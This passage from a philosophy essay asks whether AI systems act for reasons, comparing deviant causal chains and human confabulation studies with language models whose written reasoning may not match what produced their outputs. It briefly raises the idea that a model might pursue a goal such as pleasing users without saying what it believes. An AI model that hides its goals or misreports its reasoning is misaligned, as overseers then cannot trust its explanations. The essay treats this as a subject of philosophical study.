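# Do People Pass the Tests of Genuine Action That AI Is Asked to Pass?

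## What does it mean for an action to be caused in the right way?

Philosophers of action try to distinguish what people do from what merely happens to them. A woman who raises her arm to hail a taxi is acting, but a sleeper whose arm jerks up when somebody tickles him is not, even if their arms move in the same way. According to the causal theory of action, the most widely accepted account of this difference, behaviour is an intentional action when the agent's beliefs, desires or intentions cause it in the right way.

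The theory now also figures in a dispute about artificial intelligence. Some critics deny that AI systems act for reasons, because the reasons a system states do not match what produced its behaviour, or because nothing like a conscious decision preceded it. Others reply that people often fail the same tests, so failing them cannot show that AI systems do not act. The strength of this parity argument depends a good deal on what "in the right way" means, and philosophers have disagreed about that for some fifty years.

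### Reasons as causes

The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave the theory its modern form in a 1963 paper, reprinted in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). His example is a man who flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light. The flip also lights the room and, unknown to the man, warns a prowler that somebody is home. Davidson counts this as one action under four descriptions. The man intentionally turned on the light, but he did not intentionally warn the prowler, because he had no reason to warn anyone.

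A reason in this sense combines a favourable attitude towards some kind of action, such as a desire, a sense of duty or a passing whim, with a belief that what one is doing is an action of that kind. The man wants the light on and believes that flipping the switch will turn it on. This desire and belief explain why flipping the switch makes sense to him, and Davidson's central claim is that they also cause him to flip it.

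Davidson's argument for bringing in causes is that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, yet not do it for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Action* gives the example of Larry, who goes to the barber. Larry wants a haircut, and he would also like a bottle of cream soda, which he believes the barber sells. Either desire would make sense of the trip, but suppose he went for the haircut. On the causal theory, this is true because his desire for a haircut, and not his desire for a soda, caused him to go.

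Davidson was writing against philosophers, many of them influenced by Wittgenstein, who held that a reason explains an action by making it intelligible, and that this is different from naming a cause. He agreed that reasons make actions intelligible. But both of Larry's wishes make the trip intelligible, so intelligibility alone is not enough to identify the one he acted on. Some philosophers who still reject the causal theory identify it by asking what the person would have done if circumstances had been different. Larry, for example, would have gone even if the barber had run out of soda. This is a serious alternative, but it is unclear what makes such a statement true, if not a cause.

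On Davidson's 1963 account, an action requires little conscious thought. When a driver signals a turn, the mental event that causes it may be only his noticing the corner. In a later essay, Davidson describes a cook who adds sage to a stew to improve the taste. The cook need not reason about it first, as long as he has attitudes from which he could have reasoned his way to adding the sage, had he been aware of them and had the time.

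The second is that agents can be wrong about their own reasons. A man who poisons Charles may want both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way, and he may be mistaken about which motive made him do it. Davidson thought such errors were rare and that people usually know their reasons without evidence. He did not think the errors threatened the claim that reasons are causes.

### The climber who lets go

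Ten years later, Davidson published the example that has been a problem for the theory ever since. A climber is holding another man on a rope, and the case meets each of the theory's conditions.

The climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger of the other man, and he believes that he could do this by loosening his hold. The thought unnerves him so badly that he loses his grip. His desire and belief have therefore caused the very movement they favour, which meets every condition of the theory given so far. Yet he never chose to let go, and he did not do it intentionally.

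Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. The agent's reasons cause the behaviour they favour, but by a route that keeps it from being an intentional action. Adding a link to the chain does not obviously help. One could require that the desire and belief first produce a further desire, to loosen the hold, which then moves the hands. But Davidson points out that this second desire could also work by unnerving the climber, and the same question returns for each new link. Requiring a full intention is not enough either. The philosopher Geert Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, notes that one can easily rewrite the story so that the climber forms the intention to let go immediately, and only afterwards loses control of his hands.

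A second example of Davidson's, which he took from Daniel Bennett, looks similar but raises a different problem. A man shoots at his enemy and misses widely, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The gunman wanted this death and caused it, but he did not kill the man intentionally. He did intentionally pull the trigger and shoot at his enemy, and his reasons produced his movement in the ordinary way. The causal chain deviated only afterwards, between the movement and its result, which is called consequential deviance. In the climber's case the chain deviates earlier, between the mental state and the movement. This is called basic deviance, and as Keil stresses, there is no description under which the climber acted at all.

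The usual remedy for consequential deviance is to compare what happened with the agent's plan, which did not include the pigs. Keil is not satisfied with that, because hardly anything happens exactly as planned. A footballer whose shot brushes the goalkeeper's glove on its way into the net, for example, has still scored intentionally. Basic deviance is the kind that matters here, because the dispute about AI and people concerns what lies between an agent's reasons and its behaviour, and whether the behaviour is an action at all.

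### Why Davidson refused to define "the right way"

In 1963 Davidson believed that somebody would eventually define the right way without circularity. By 1973 he despaired of "spelling out" how attitudes must cause an action if they are to be the reasons for it.

Davidson's argument runs roughly as follows. Suppose someone completed the list of conditions, so that it excluded every deviant chain. One could then drop the word "cause" and say that whenever these conditions hold, the agent performs an intentional action of a certain type. That would be a strict law of human behaviour. But Davidson held that no strict law can connect beliefs and desires, described as such, with physical events. We attribute beliefs and desires to people partly by asking what it would be reasonable for them to think and want, given the rest of what they think and want, and no standard of reasonableness plays a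 part in physics. He concluded that there is no such law and that nobody will complete the list. In a 1987 essay, reprinted in *Problems of Rationality* (2004), he wrote that "several clever philosophers" had tried to eliminate the deviant chains, but that he remained unconvinced.

The first step of this argument seems the weakest. A condition could exclude the climber and still contain the word "cause". Such a condition would classify behaviour as action or accident after it occurs, without predicting when anyone will act. This kind of classification may not need a strict law.

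Keil defends Davidson's pessimism on partly different grounds. He argues that there is no natural difference between normal and deviant chains. When nervousness makes the climber's hand open, no law of physiology is broken. Keil compares deviant chains to the side effects of a medicine, which differ from its main effect only in that nobody wanted them. He therefore objects to the philosopher Alvin Goldman's proposal to leave the right way for neurophysiologists to discover. Before they could look for what the deviant cases have in common in the brain, someone would have to tell them which cases are deviant, and that person would have to rely on the notion of doing something intentionally. Keil makes a related complaint about philosophers who say that the climber lacked "control". The climber did lack it, but control is very close to what the theory was supposed to explain.

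Keil does answer the question in his title. He compares intentions to novels, which leave most details open. Flaubert may never tell us whether Emma Bovary has a mole on her shoulder, and an agent cannot rule out in advance every odd route to his goal. Once he knows what happened, he can say "I didn't mean to do it like that", and a causal chain is deviant when it departs from the course of events that would have matched this more specific version of his intention. A causal theorist cannot use this answer, since a judgement made after the event did not cause the event. The answer also gives the agent's own word unusual weight, but he is an authority on how he meant things to go, not on what moved his hands, and Keil allows that a chain may be deviant even if nobody ever finds out.

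Keil is less pessimistic about basic deviance than Davidson was. He thinks it is the easier of the two problems, and he leaves open the philosopher Alfred Mele's suggestion that cases like the climber's share some identifiable fault in the system that controls movement. So his defence shows that, without using words like "control" that already belong to the idea of action, it is hard to say how the climber differs from someone who lets go on purpose, but it does not show that there is no difference.

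### The usual repairs

Plenty of philosophers have tried anyway, and there is no agreed solution. Three kinds of repair come up most often.

- **Sensitivity to reasons.** The behaviour must be such that it would have been different had the agent's reasons been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this to the climber: his hands would have opened in the same way if the rope had been stickier, or if he had realised that a safety latch held it to his hips.
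- **Guidance of the movement.** The agent must be steering the movement while it goes on, or at least be ready to correct it. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, takes up Harry Frankfurt's example of a driver who lets his car coast downhill and never touches the wheel, but who would and could step in if the car began to drift.
- **Exercise of a skill.** The movement must come from an ability that the agent has, in the way that ability normally works. Yashin (2025), in *Causal Deviance in Brain–Computer Interfaces (BCIs)*, surveys several versions, some of which appeal to the evolved function of intentions and others to how reliably an intention of that sort leads to that sort of result.

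Philosophers disagree about whether these really are repairs. Di Nucci thinks that guidance should replace the causal theory, and Keil objects that the sensitivity condition goes beyond what Davidson's version of the theory can use. For comparing people with AI, this dispute matters less than the fact that none of the three mentions self-knowledge or consciousness. A climber who correctly reports that panic opened his hands knows what caused his movement, but he still has not acted.

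According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency*, defenders of the causal theory often add that the relevant attitudes can cause an action without the agent consciously calling them to mind, although few would accept that all our actions are like that. A rival tradition, which goes back to the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, makes an agent's knowledge of what she is doing part of intentional action. But the problem of the climber does not imply that an agent must correctly report its reasons, recognise its own choices or start with a conscious intention. Any such requirement needs a separate argument. Requiring correct reports is awkward for people in particular because they sometimes confabulate, which means they sincerely give a false or ungrounded explanation of their own behaviour without realising it.

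### Language models as candidates for action

The AI systems in the dispute are mostly language models. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. The first stage of training automatically adjusts those numbers until the model is good at predicting how passages of text continue. Later stages make the model more likely to produce outputs that human raters prefer or that pass some check, such as a test of whether code runs correctly. The finished model writes one word or piece of a word at a time, adding each to the text before producing the next. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools such as a web browser or a command line and let it work in a loop, in which the model writes a command, other software carries it out and returns the result, and the model continues until the task is done. Many models also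 write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning can affect the answer because each new word depends on the words before it, but nothing in the procedure guarantees that the reasoning names the factors that produced the answer.

In another essay in *Problems of Rationality*, Davidson finds no certain reason in principle why a computer could not think, intend and act like a person. It would need to have learned from its own causal interactions with the world, and it would need a great many beliefs and desires, because one cannot have a single belief on its own. Whether any present system has beliefs and desires is a separate question, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "far from obvious" if they must be real inner states and not just a useful way of predicting behaviour. The parity argument leaves that question open and concerns what should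 follow if a system does have something like reasons, and then misreports them or acts on them without anything like a conscious decision.

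## How does the argument from human failure run?

A manager is choosing between two applicants for a job, Moreno and Shaw, who each have nine years of experience and are equally matched in the rest of their files. She picks Moreno, whose name comes first on the list, and when a colleague asks why, she cites Moreno's experience. The company also gives the two files to a language model, which picks Moreno and gives the same explanation. Suppose the order of the names decided both choices, so that if Shaw had been listed first, the manager and the model would both have picked Shaw and still cited experience.

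A critic might say that the model did not choose Moreno for a reason, because the reason it stated favours Shaw just as much. The same is true of the manager, however, and few people would conclude that she did not act. The parity argument turns this reply into a general one:

1. Critics deny that an AI system acts, on the ground that it fails some requirement.
2. People sometimes fail the same requirement.
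3. People are acting on those occasions too.
4. Therefore the requirement is not a condition on action, and an AI system's failure to meet it does not show that the system does not act.

The argument needs the words "on those occasions." People may often act and sometimes misreport their reasons, but that would prove nothing if the cases they misreport were exactly those in which they were not acting.

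This numbered version is a reconstruction from debates about introspection and transparency, and nobody seems to have stated it in terms of deviant causal chains. The closest published reasoning is in *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025), though its parity argument is about mechanisms rather than failed tests. The paper discusses critics who think that beliefs and desires are superfluous in explaining what a language model does, since matrix multiplication or next-word prediction already explains it. But neurons explain what people do, and most of us do not think this makes human beliefs superfluous. These critics must therefore either accept the same reasoning against human minds or explain why it works only against models.

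The psychological experiments on people come into the discussion through papers on explanation and self-knowledge, so the argument goes beyond those papers when it applies the experiments to action. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) compares models' inaccurate explanations with human confabulation, but as a cautionary analogy, and it warns against treating models as human. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) draws a similar comparison, and *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) cites research on choice blindness, in which people fail to report that somebody has secretly swapped their choice. Restating the argument in terms of deviance would take further work, because the climber's wish to be rid of the weight caused his hands to open, whereas the manager's regard for experience may have played no part in her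 preferring Moreno to Shaw.

### Keshet's case against agency

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) makes one of the fuller recent cases on the critics' side. He argues that language models cannot be morally responsible for what they produce, because responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to a course of action and answer for it. He thinks such an agent needs two things.

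The agent needs "intrinsic intentionality", which means that its inner states are about something for the agent itself. A thermometer's reading is about the temperature only for the people who read it, and Keshet thinks a model's outputs likewise have meaning only for the people who read them. The agent also needs the capacity for self-attributed action, so that it can recognise what it does as its own and endorse or disown it. Someone who deliberately deceives another person has this relation to the deception, but someone who injures another person during an epileptic seizure does not have it to the injury.

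The title of his paper refers to how models produce text. At each step a model computes a probability for every possible next word and usually samples one, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. Keshet argues that randomness does not make anyone the author of anything, even if sampling may look like choosing between alternatives. He extends the point to models that write out a chain of thought, since a system may generate several explanations and keep the most frequent one without treating any of them as a reason.

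Keshet's conclusion is about responsibility, which requires more than action does. A two-year-old who throws a cup on the floor is acting, whether or not anybody should blame her. But some of his premises would also count against the claim that models act, particularly his premise that reasons do not guide what models do. He argues mostly from how engineers build and train these systems, not from their results on any test that people also take.

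### Four requirements

Critics seldom state their requirements for genuine action as precisely as the parity argument needs. Four requirements can still be found in their writing, and each can be applied to both the manager and the model.

The **report requirement** is that an agent can correctly say what caused its behaviour. Both fail it here, though the manager is not lying, since she believes what she says about Moreno's experience. Doubts about chains of thought rest on something like this requirement. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe evidence that the logical validity of the written steps can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is correct. Models can even do better after training on nonsensical steps. Some critics infer that the steps are not good evidence of real reasoning. Keshet has a looser requirement, that an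 agent can answer for its action, justify it or repudiate it. The manager could do that quite well without knowing what made her pick Moreno.

Suppose a colleague moves the tick on the manager's form to Shaw and shows it to her the next day, and the manager explains why she preferred Shaw. She fails the **recognition requirement**, which is that an agent can tell a choice it made from one it did not make. A researcher can set the model a similar test by editing the conversation so that its earlier answer reads "Shaw". Suppose the model defends Shaw too. The comparison is not perfectly fair, because the conversation is often the model's only record of what it answered, while the manager also has her memory. Keshet's self-attributed action is close to this requirement. He writes that models have no unified perspective from which they could endorse or disavow an output.

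The **initiation requirement** is that a conscious intention must come before the behaviour and start it. The manager may have seen the top name and ticked it before she was aware of deciding anything. The model gave Moreno's name as the first word of its answer, with no reasoning before it, and there is little reason to think that a conscious intention preceded that word. Critics of AI tend to hold related but weaker requirements. Keshet objects that sampling involves no deliberation or commitment. Millière and Buckner, drawing on work by the philosopher Leonard Dung, describe models as closer to passive tools than to "self-initiating actors", partly because models wait for a prompt. But waiting for a prompt does not rule out action, since a clerk who does only what others ask is still acting.

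The **sensitivity requirement** is harder to apply. Like the repair to the causal theory that it comes from, it asks whether different reasons would have led to different behaviour. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, gives a more exact version as part of a checklist that he applies to people and AI alike. For a mental state to be the "difference-making cause" of an action, two things must be true:

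- without that state, the person would not perform the action;
- with that state, in other similar circumstances, the person would perform it.

If the state is the manager's wish for an experienced colleague and the action is picking Moreno over Shaw, the second condition fails, because with the names reversed she would have had the same wish and picked Shaw. But suppose Shaw had been at the top of the list and a beginner. If the manager would then have moved down to Moreno, but would not have done so had she not cared about experience, her wish does explain why she picked somebody experienced. She is sensitive to experience, although it did not break the tie between Moreno and Shaw.

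The model may well show the same pattern, which is easy to check by changing the files or the instructions and running the model again. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) offers a definition of intention that researchers can test in this way. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. If all the manager wants is an experienced colleague, Shaw would have been just as good, so by this definition she intended to get one when she picked Moreno. That part of her explanation is true, and her only mistake is to offer it as the reason she chose Moreno over Shaw.

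Keshet says that models lack "reasons-responsive control" here. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) makes a related demand for causal evidence that an objective organises the system's behaviour, and also that the objective belongs to the system. It compares this demand to Davidson's point about reasons and causes. If somebody puts a goal into the prompt, the prompt may be enough to explain what follows. Requiring that the objective belong to the system seems to me to go beyond sensitivity, and the manager might struggle to meet that requirement too, as she is looking for experience because her employer told her to.

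### Authors who defend attitudes in models

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They divide the question into whether models represent the world and whether models have stable dispositions to act.

Millière and Buckner are fairly confident about representation. One of their main examples is a model that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers then trained a separate program to read the state of each square from the model's internal activity, and it was wrong only 1.7% of the time. Millière and Buckner add that when researchers altered the internal state for a square, the model's next move changed to suit the altered board. This counts against the view that a system trained on prediction can have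 nothing inside it that guides its behaviour in an intelligible way. Millière and Buckner call that inference the "redescription fallacy", because it mistakes the goal of training for a full description of what the trained system does. Admittedly, representing a square on an Othello board is very different from representing a reason for hiring somebody.

Goldstein and Levinstein are much more careful about action. They find it natural to attribute plans and goals to coding agents, which divide a task into parts, test their work and change their approach when something fails. But users set these agents' goals, and a new session typically starts with no memory of earlier ones. They take instability to be the most serious difficulty. Slightly rewording a question can make a model behave very differently, which makes it hard to say that the model is pursuing any one goal. The effect of name order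 on the choice between Moreno and Shaw is a small example of this.

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. Perhaps each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so that the one playing chess has no interest in the poem that another wrote yesterday. Or perhaps a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the varied outputs, and the model does not always say what it believes. The second reply preserves the model's goals but makes its reports unreliable, so a defender who takes it can hardly also insist on the report requirement. Goldstein and Levinstein do not claim that either reply succeeds, and leave open whether models have the dispositions that beliefs and desires require.

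They use parity reasoning themselves in two places. They answer the objection that models only learn statistical patterns by saying that human cognition also involves a good deal of pattern learning. They answer the worry that a model keeps nothing it learned during a conversation by saying that people often forget things too. The second comparison is rather weak, because people forget some of what they learn, while such a model loses all of it.

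Other authors go further. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who consider ChatGPT "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent". As Millière and Buckner explain their argument, we reliably recognise when somebody answers a question, and we should trust the same practice with a chatbot. Answering presupposes beliefs and intentions, so if we are justified in saying that the chatbot answers, we are also justified in attributing these to it. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) reaches a similar result from theories, including Davidson's, on which to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways that they would make rational. These arguments support the idea that the model has reasons of some kind, but they do not establish which of its reasons, if any, produced the choice of Moreno.

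### What the argument can prove

If all the premises are true, one human action that fails a requirement shows that the requirement is not necessary for action. But something else that fails it may still not be acting. Penguins are birds that cannot fly, but a stone is not a bird just because it cannot fly either. The fact that people fail too therefore removes an objection to AI agency without giving any reason to believe in it. A positive case needs other evidence, such as the kind that Goldstein and Levinstein collect.

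The objection may survive in a weaker form, because something can be evidence of action without being necessary for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents misreport the cause of one choice in five, and that systems which merely produce plausible text misreport four in five. A misreport is then four times as likely from a system that is not an agent, and someone who thought a model had an even chance of being an agent should lower that to 20% after a single misreport. If both misreported equally often, a misreport would be no evidence at all. So a single human failure is enough to refute a strict requirement, but the strength of the weaker objection depends on how often people fail.

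It also matters whether the requirement applies to each action or to the agent. The manager's case alone refutes the claim that every action must come with a correct report. But her one mistake about a tie between two applicants is hardly evidence against the claim that an agent must be able to report its reasons in general. Keshet's requirement is of the general kind, since he asks for a capacity for self-attributed action. The parity argument can succeed against him only if people fail generally, at least for some large class of actions, or if models turn out to have the capacity.

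Grzankowski and colleagues rely on much the same distinction in defending models. People commonly judge that two things are more likely to be true together than one of them is on its own, which is impossible, yet nobody concludes that people are incapable of thinking about probability. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although the story is about Noah. A real capacity can still fail in predictable places. Critics can also use this point, saying that the manager's mistake is a lapse in an ability she has, while the model's identical mistake shows that it never had the ability. The shortlist cannot show which side is right, because a single mistake looks the same whether the ability lapsed or was never there.

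### Three ways out

Anyone who accepts that people fail a requirement has to give something up, and can do so in three ways. They don't have to choose the same way for all four requirements.

One can **drop the requirement**. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe agency as a profile of seven capacities that come in degrees: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. Their list does not require an agent to report its reasons correctly or to start its actions consciously. This fits a wider complaint, described by Millière and Buckner, that demanding accounts of reasoning are over-intellectualised and exclude animals and much of what people do unconsciously. But the resulting threshold is low. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny some degree of agency to a sponge larva or a robotic vacuum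 cleaner, so meeting their threshold may not show much about a model. Sensitivity is also harder to drop than the other requirements, at least for a causal theorist, because without it little remains of the idea that an agent's reasons produced its behaviour.

One can **deny that people act** in such cases. The blunt version of this reply is hard to believe. The manager filled a post, and if Shaw complained, she could not reply that the tick on the form merely happened to her. A milder version uses Davidson's point that one action has many descriptions. She intentionally picked an experienced applicant, but there was no reason for which she picked Moreno rather than Shaw. This seems to me right about her. If the model passes the test with the beginner at the top of the list, it is unclear why we should not say the same about the model, provided it has reasons at all. How much of ordinary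 life the milder version affects depends on how often people's reasons fail to settle what they do.

Or one can **find a difference** between people and AI that explains why the same failure counts against only one of them. The difference must be relevant to action, and it cannot just be that one of them is a machine. Philosophers have proposed several, and Keshet's intrinsic intentionality would do if he could establish that people have it and models do not. But then the four requirements, and the model's failures to meet them, would no longer matter, because the model would not be an agent even if it reported its reasons perfectly and caught every swapped answer. A difference in capacity is more closely connected to the tests, because repeated testing is one of the main ways to find out whether the manager and the model differ in what they can do.

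## Do people know what made them act?

The manager who picked Moreno because his name came first is invented, but psychologists have put real people in much the same position. In the 1970s, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson laid out four pairs of nylon stockings in a Michigan bargain store and asked shoppers which pair was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but almost nobody noticed.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reported that the 52 shoppers preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one. Wilson later gave the shares, from left to right, as 12%, 17%, 31% and 40%. When asked for their reasons, shoppers cited qualities such as the knit or the sheerness, and nobody mentioned position. When asked directly whether position might have had an effect, virtually all of them denied it, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer.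 Wilson later recalled one exception, a woman taking three psychology courses who thought position had probably influenced her. She may also have been wrong, since she had chosen the second pair from the left.

This study is small given how heavily people rely on it. If position had made no difference, about 13 people would have chosen each pair, but about eight more than that chose the one on the far right. That is evidence that position influenced the group, but we can't tell from it which shoppers were influenced. Nisbett and Wilson also admit that some shoppers may have denied the effect to avoid looking silly.

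It is also unclear that position was the real cause. Nisbett and Wilson themselves guessed that shoppers like to look around before they commit, which favours whatever they see last. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, turn this into an objection, arguing that shoppers may have compared the pairs one by one from left to right. If the stockings are identical, a shopper who does this and switches whenever the next pair seems at least as good will end up at the far right. She will be correct to say that she was judging quality and did not care about position. Her only mistake will be to think that the last pair had the finer knit. Sher and Winkielman (2014) reply that Newell and Shanks understate the evidence for unconscious influences in general. That may be true, but it does not settle what caused these shoppers' choices.

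### Maier's two cords

The cause of people's behavior is clearer in an older experiment. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from the ceiling of a laboratory and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone holding one to reach the other. People soon found a few solutions, such as lengthening one cord with an extension lead, and each time Maier told them to find a different one. Most could not find the last solution, which was to tie a weight to one cord and set it swinging.

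After several minutes Maier, who had been wandering around the room, casually set one of the cords swinging. People then typically thought of using a pendulum within 45 seconds. When asked how they got the idea, they said things like "It just dawned on me", and a psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Slightly less than a third of them mentioned Maier's hint, and only after persistent questioning.

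Even that third may have been guessing. Maier had found that twirling a weight on a cord was useless as a hint, and he showed it to some people before giving them the real hint, a swinging cord. All of them said the useless hint had helped and the swinging cord had not.

These people were wrong about where their idea had come from. If Maier had asked why they were tying pliers to a cord, they would presumably have said that they wanted to swing the cord within reach, and they would have been right. Somebody can know her reason for doing something without knowing what made her think of it. The stocking study is a bigger problem for the report requirement, because the reason the shoppers gave applied equally to every pair.

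### Why outside observers matter

Like the manager's mistake, these could be lapses in a real ability to know what causes one's behaviour. But correct reports do not prove that people have this ability, because they can often guess the cause correctly. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may have noticed this at the time, or he may just know that people tend to enjoy parties for that reason.

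Nisbett and Wilson therefore compared people's explanations with the guesses of outsiders. The main test was an experiment that Nisbett ran with Nancy Bellows, in which women read a long file on an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five factors: whether the file described the applicant as attractive, as having excellent academic credentials, as having spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and as having been in a serious car accident, and whether the participant expected to meet her. Each participant rated the applicant in four ways and then said how each factor had affected each rating. A separate group of observers never saw a file and only answered questions such as how much more they would like somebody who was physically attractive.

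Different participants had read different versions, so the researchers could work out how much each factor had changed the average rating. They then compared these effects with what the participants and observers said. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| Rating of the applicant | Participants' reports and the true effects | Participants' reports and observers' guesses |
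|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Participants knew what had affected their ratings of her intelligence, but the observers did just as well, with a correlation of 0.98. Participants did very badly on the other three ratings, and the observers made nearly the same mistakes.

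Participants' mistakes matched those of people who had never seen the file, which suggests that both groups relied on the same common beliefs about what affects people's opinions. If participants had instead looked inward and sometimes misread what they found, there would be little reason for their mistakes to match. The common beliefs are roughly right about intelligence, because our culture is fairly clear about what counts as a sign of it, but they are poor guides to why we like someone. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report shows awareness only if the person is more accurate than an observer who has only a general description of the situation.

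By that standard, somebody could confabulate and still be right. The manager may say that Moreno's clean record counted in his favour, and she may be correct. But if any stranger would have guessed the same, her answer is no evidence that she has special knowledge of her own mind.

The comparison has weaknesses. Each correlation rests on averages for only five factors, so the difference between 0.14 and −0.31 means very little. On intelligence, the observers' score was so close to perfect that participants could hardly have beaten it, even with complete insight. Averaging also hides the knowledge an insider is most likely to have. If one woman warms to clumsy people and another finds them irritating, each may know this about herself, but the two effects cancel out in the average. Early critics also complained that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly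 cannot report. A reanalysis of the Nisbett and Bellows data found clear evidence that participants had some access to these processes.

### Patients with a divided brain

The most vivid examples of confabulation come from a few people with severe epilepsy. Surgeons cut their corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, to stop their seizures. Each half controls the opposite hand and receives visual information from the opposite side of where the eyes are fixed. In most people, only the left half can produce speech.

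The neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a fifteen-year-old patient known as P. S. They showed a chicken claw to his left hemisphere and a snow scene to his right, and asked him to pick matching cards. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel. P. S. stated as fact that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. As *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* points out, one would expect his left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, to be able to explain the chicken but not the shovel, because it had no information about the snow.

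*A little history goes a long way* describes a patient whose right hemisphere could read simple commands. When researchers showed it the words "stand up", he stood, and when they asked why, he said he had needed to stretch. *Split-Brain* describes another patient, Joe, who drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on his left. His comments showed no insight into why he had drawn it.

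Gazzaniga and LeDoux suggested that everybody confabulates in this way and that the operation only makes it easier to see. The patients do show that a person can give a false explanation immediately and sincerely, without feeling that they are guessing. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens in an undivided brain, because they are a handful of people with a long history of illness, and *A little history goes a long way* notes that damage may have led some of their brains to reorganise.

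The two kinds of people also differ in what they know. *Reason and less* discusses an employer who chooses the more attractive of two similar candidates and then talks only about qualifications. It grants that this looks like split-brain confabulation but suggests that the differences may be greater than the similarities. One difference is surely that the employer has seen both candidates, whereas the speaking half of P. S.'s brain had neither seen the snow nor started the movement of his left hand. That half was in much the same position as the observers in the Nisbett and Bellows experiment, except that it believed it was explaining its own choice.

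So split-brain patients are good evidence that people can confabulate, and poor evidence of how often the rest of us do.

### What Wilson later gave up

Nisbett and Wilson's claims were more careful in places than their reputation suggests. They accepted that people know many private facts about themselves, including what they are paying attention to, what they plan to do and what they are trying to achieve. They denied only that people can observe the processes that lead from these to a judgement or choice. They also said their experiments did not show that people could never report these processes, since people might do better if researchers warned them in advance to pay attention.

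Wilson later conceded that even the distinction between private facts and processes does not hold up very well. Suppose a song reminds him of dropping his lunch out of a school window, then of the teacher he nearly hit, who coached wrestling, and then of a famous wrestler. He is aware of each thought, but the sequence also looks like a mental process, and he can report it. He came to believe that people have to infer the causes of what the unconscious mind produces, but have privileged access to the causes of what they do consciously. He said the 1977 argument had been wrong about the conscious cases.

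The importance of this concession depends on how much of our behaviour has conscious causes, and Wilson continued to think that much of it does not. Wilson and Dunn (2004), in *Self-Knowledge*, say that much of the mind is inaccessible because of how it is built, however hard people introspect. In one of their examples, joggers who have just finished a long run overestimate the slope of a hill when they describe it in words, but can still tilt a board by hand to match it accurately, apparently using information they can't consciously access.

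*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), published by Cambridge University Press for the Royal Institute of Philosophy, argues that sceptics about introspection have drawn the wrong lesson from the stocking study. It says they expect introspection to reveal the causes of a decision, when its proper object is the process of deciding. It also says they confuse introspection with reasoning about a decision or remembering it afterwards.

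This defence has some merit. The interviewers asked shoppers to explain a choice they had already made, and shoppers could be wrong about why they chose the last pair while knowing perfectly well what comparing the pairs was like. But it supports introspection, not the report requirement, which is to state the cause of the behaviour. If introspection could never reveal causes, people will need another way to meet the requirement.

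### A better test of everyday choices

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested each person on many choices, which avoids several problems with the older work. In the first two studies, each participant made 100 choices between pairs of imaginary homes to rent. A table described each home by nine attributes, such as its size, the quality of its kitchen and the amount of traffic nearby. In another study, participants chose between real films and then had to watch the trailer of one they had picked. The researchers recruited 300 people for each study and analysed data from between 235 and 251 of them.

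In the standard model of such choices, people give each attribute a weight, multiply it by the option's score on that attribute, and add up the results. Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.20, and ignores everything else. A home that scores 0.5 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen is then worth 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.415. A smaller home with a better kitchen, scoring 0.3 and 0.8, is worth 0.385, so she should take the first one.

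People also take shortcuts, and the researchers allowed for three:

- choosing on one attribute alone;
- giving equal weight to every attribute that matters at all;
- noting only which home is better on each attribute, and not by how much.

Someone who weighted size and kitchen equally would prefer the second of the two homes above, by 1.1 to 0.7. With enough choices of this kind, a computer can find the weights and shortcuts that best predict what a person chose. Morris and colleagues checked the procedure on simulated decision-makers whose weights they already knew. Only about 40% of the real participants used the full method without shortcuts. Older studies assumed that everybody did, so they probably underestimated some people's self-awareness.

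After making their choices, participants said how much each attribute had mattered to them and whether they had used each shortcut. The average correlation between a person's reported weights and the weights fitted to their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Some of this accuracy was easy to achieve, because around half the people choosing homes used a single attribute and only had to name it. Among people who used more than one attribute, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 for homes, and 0.52 for films.

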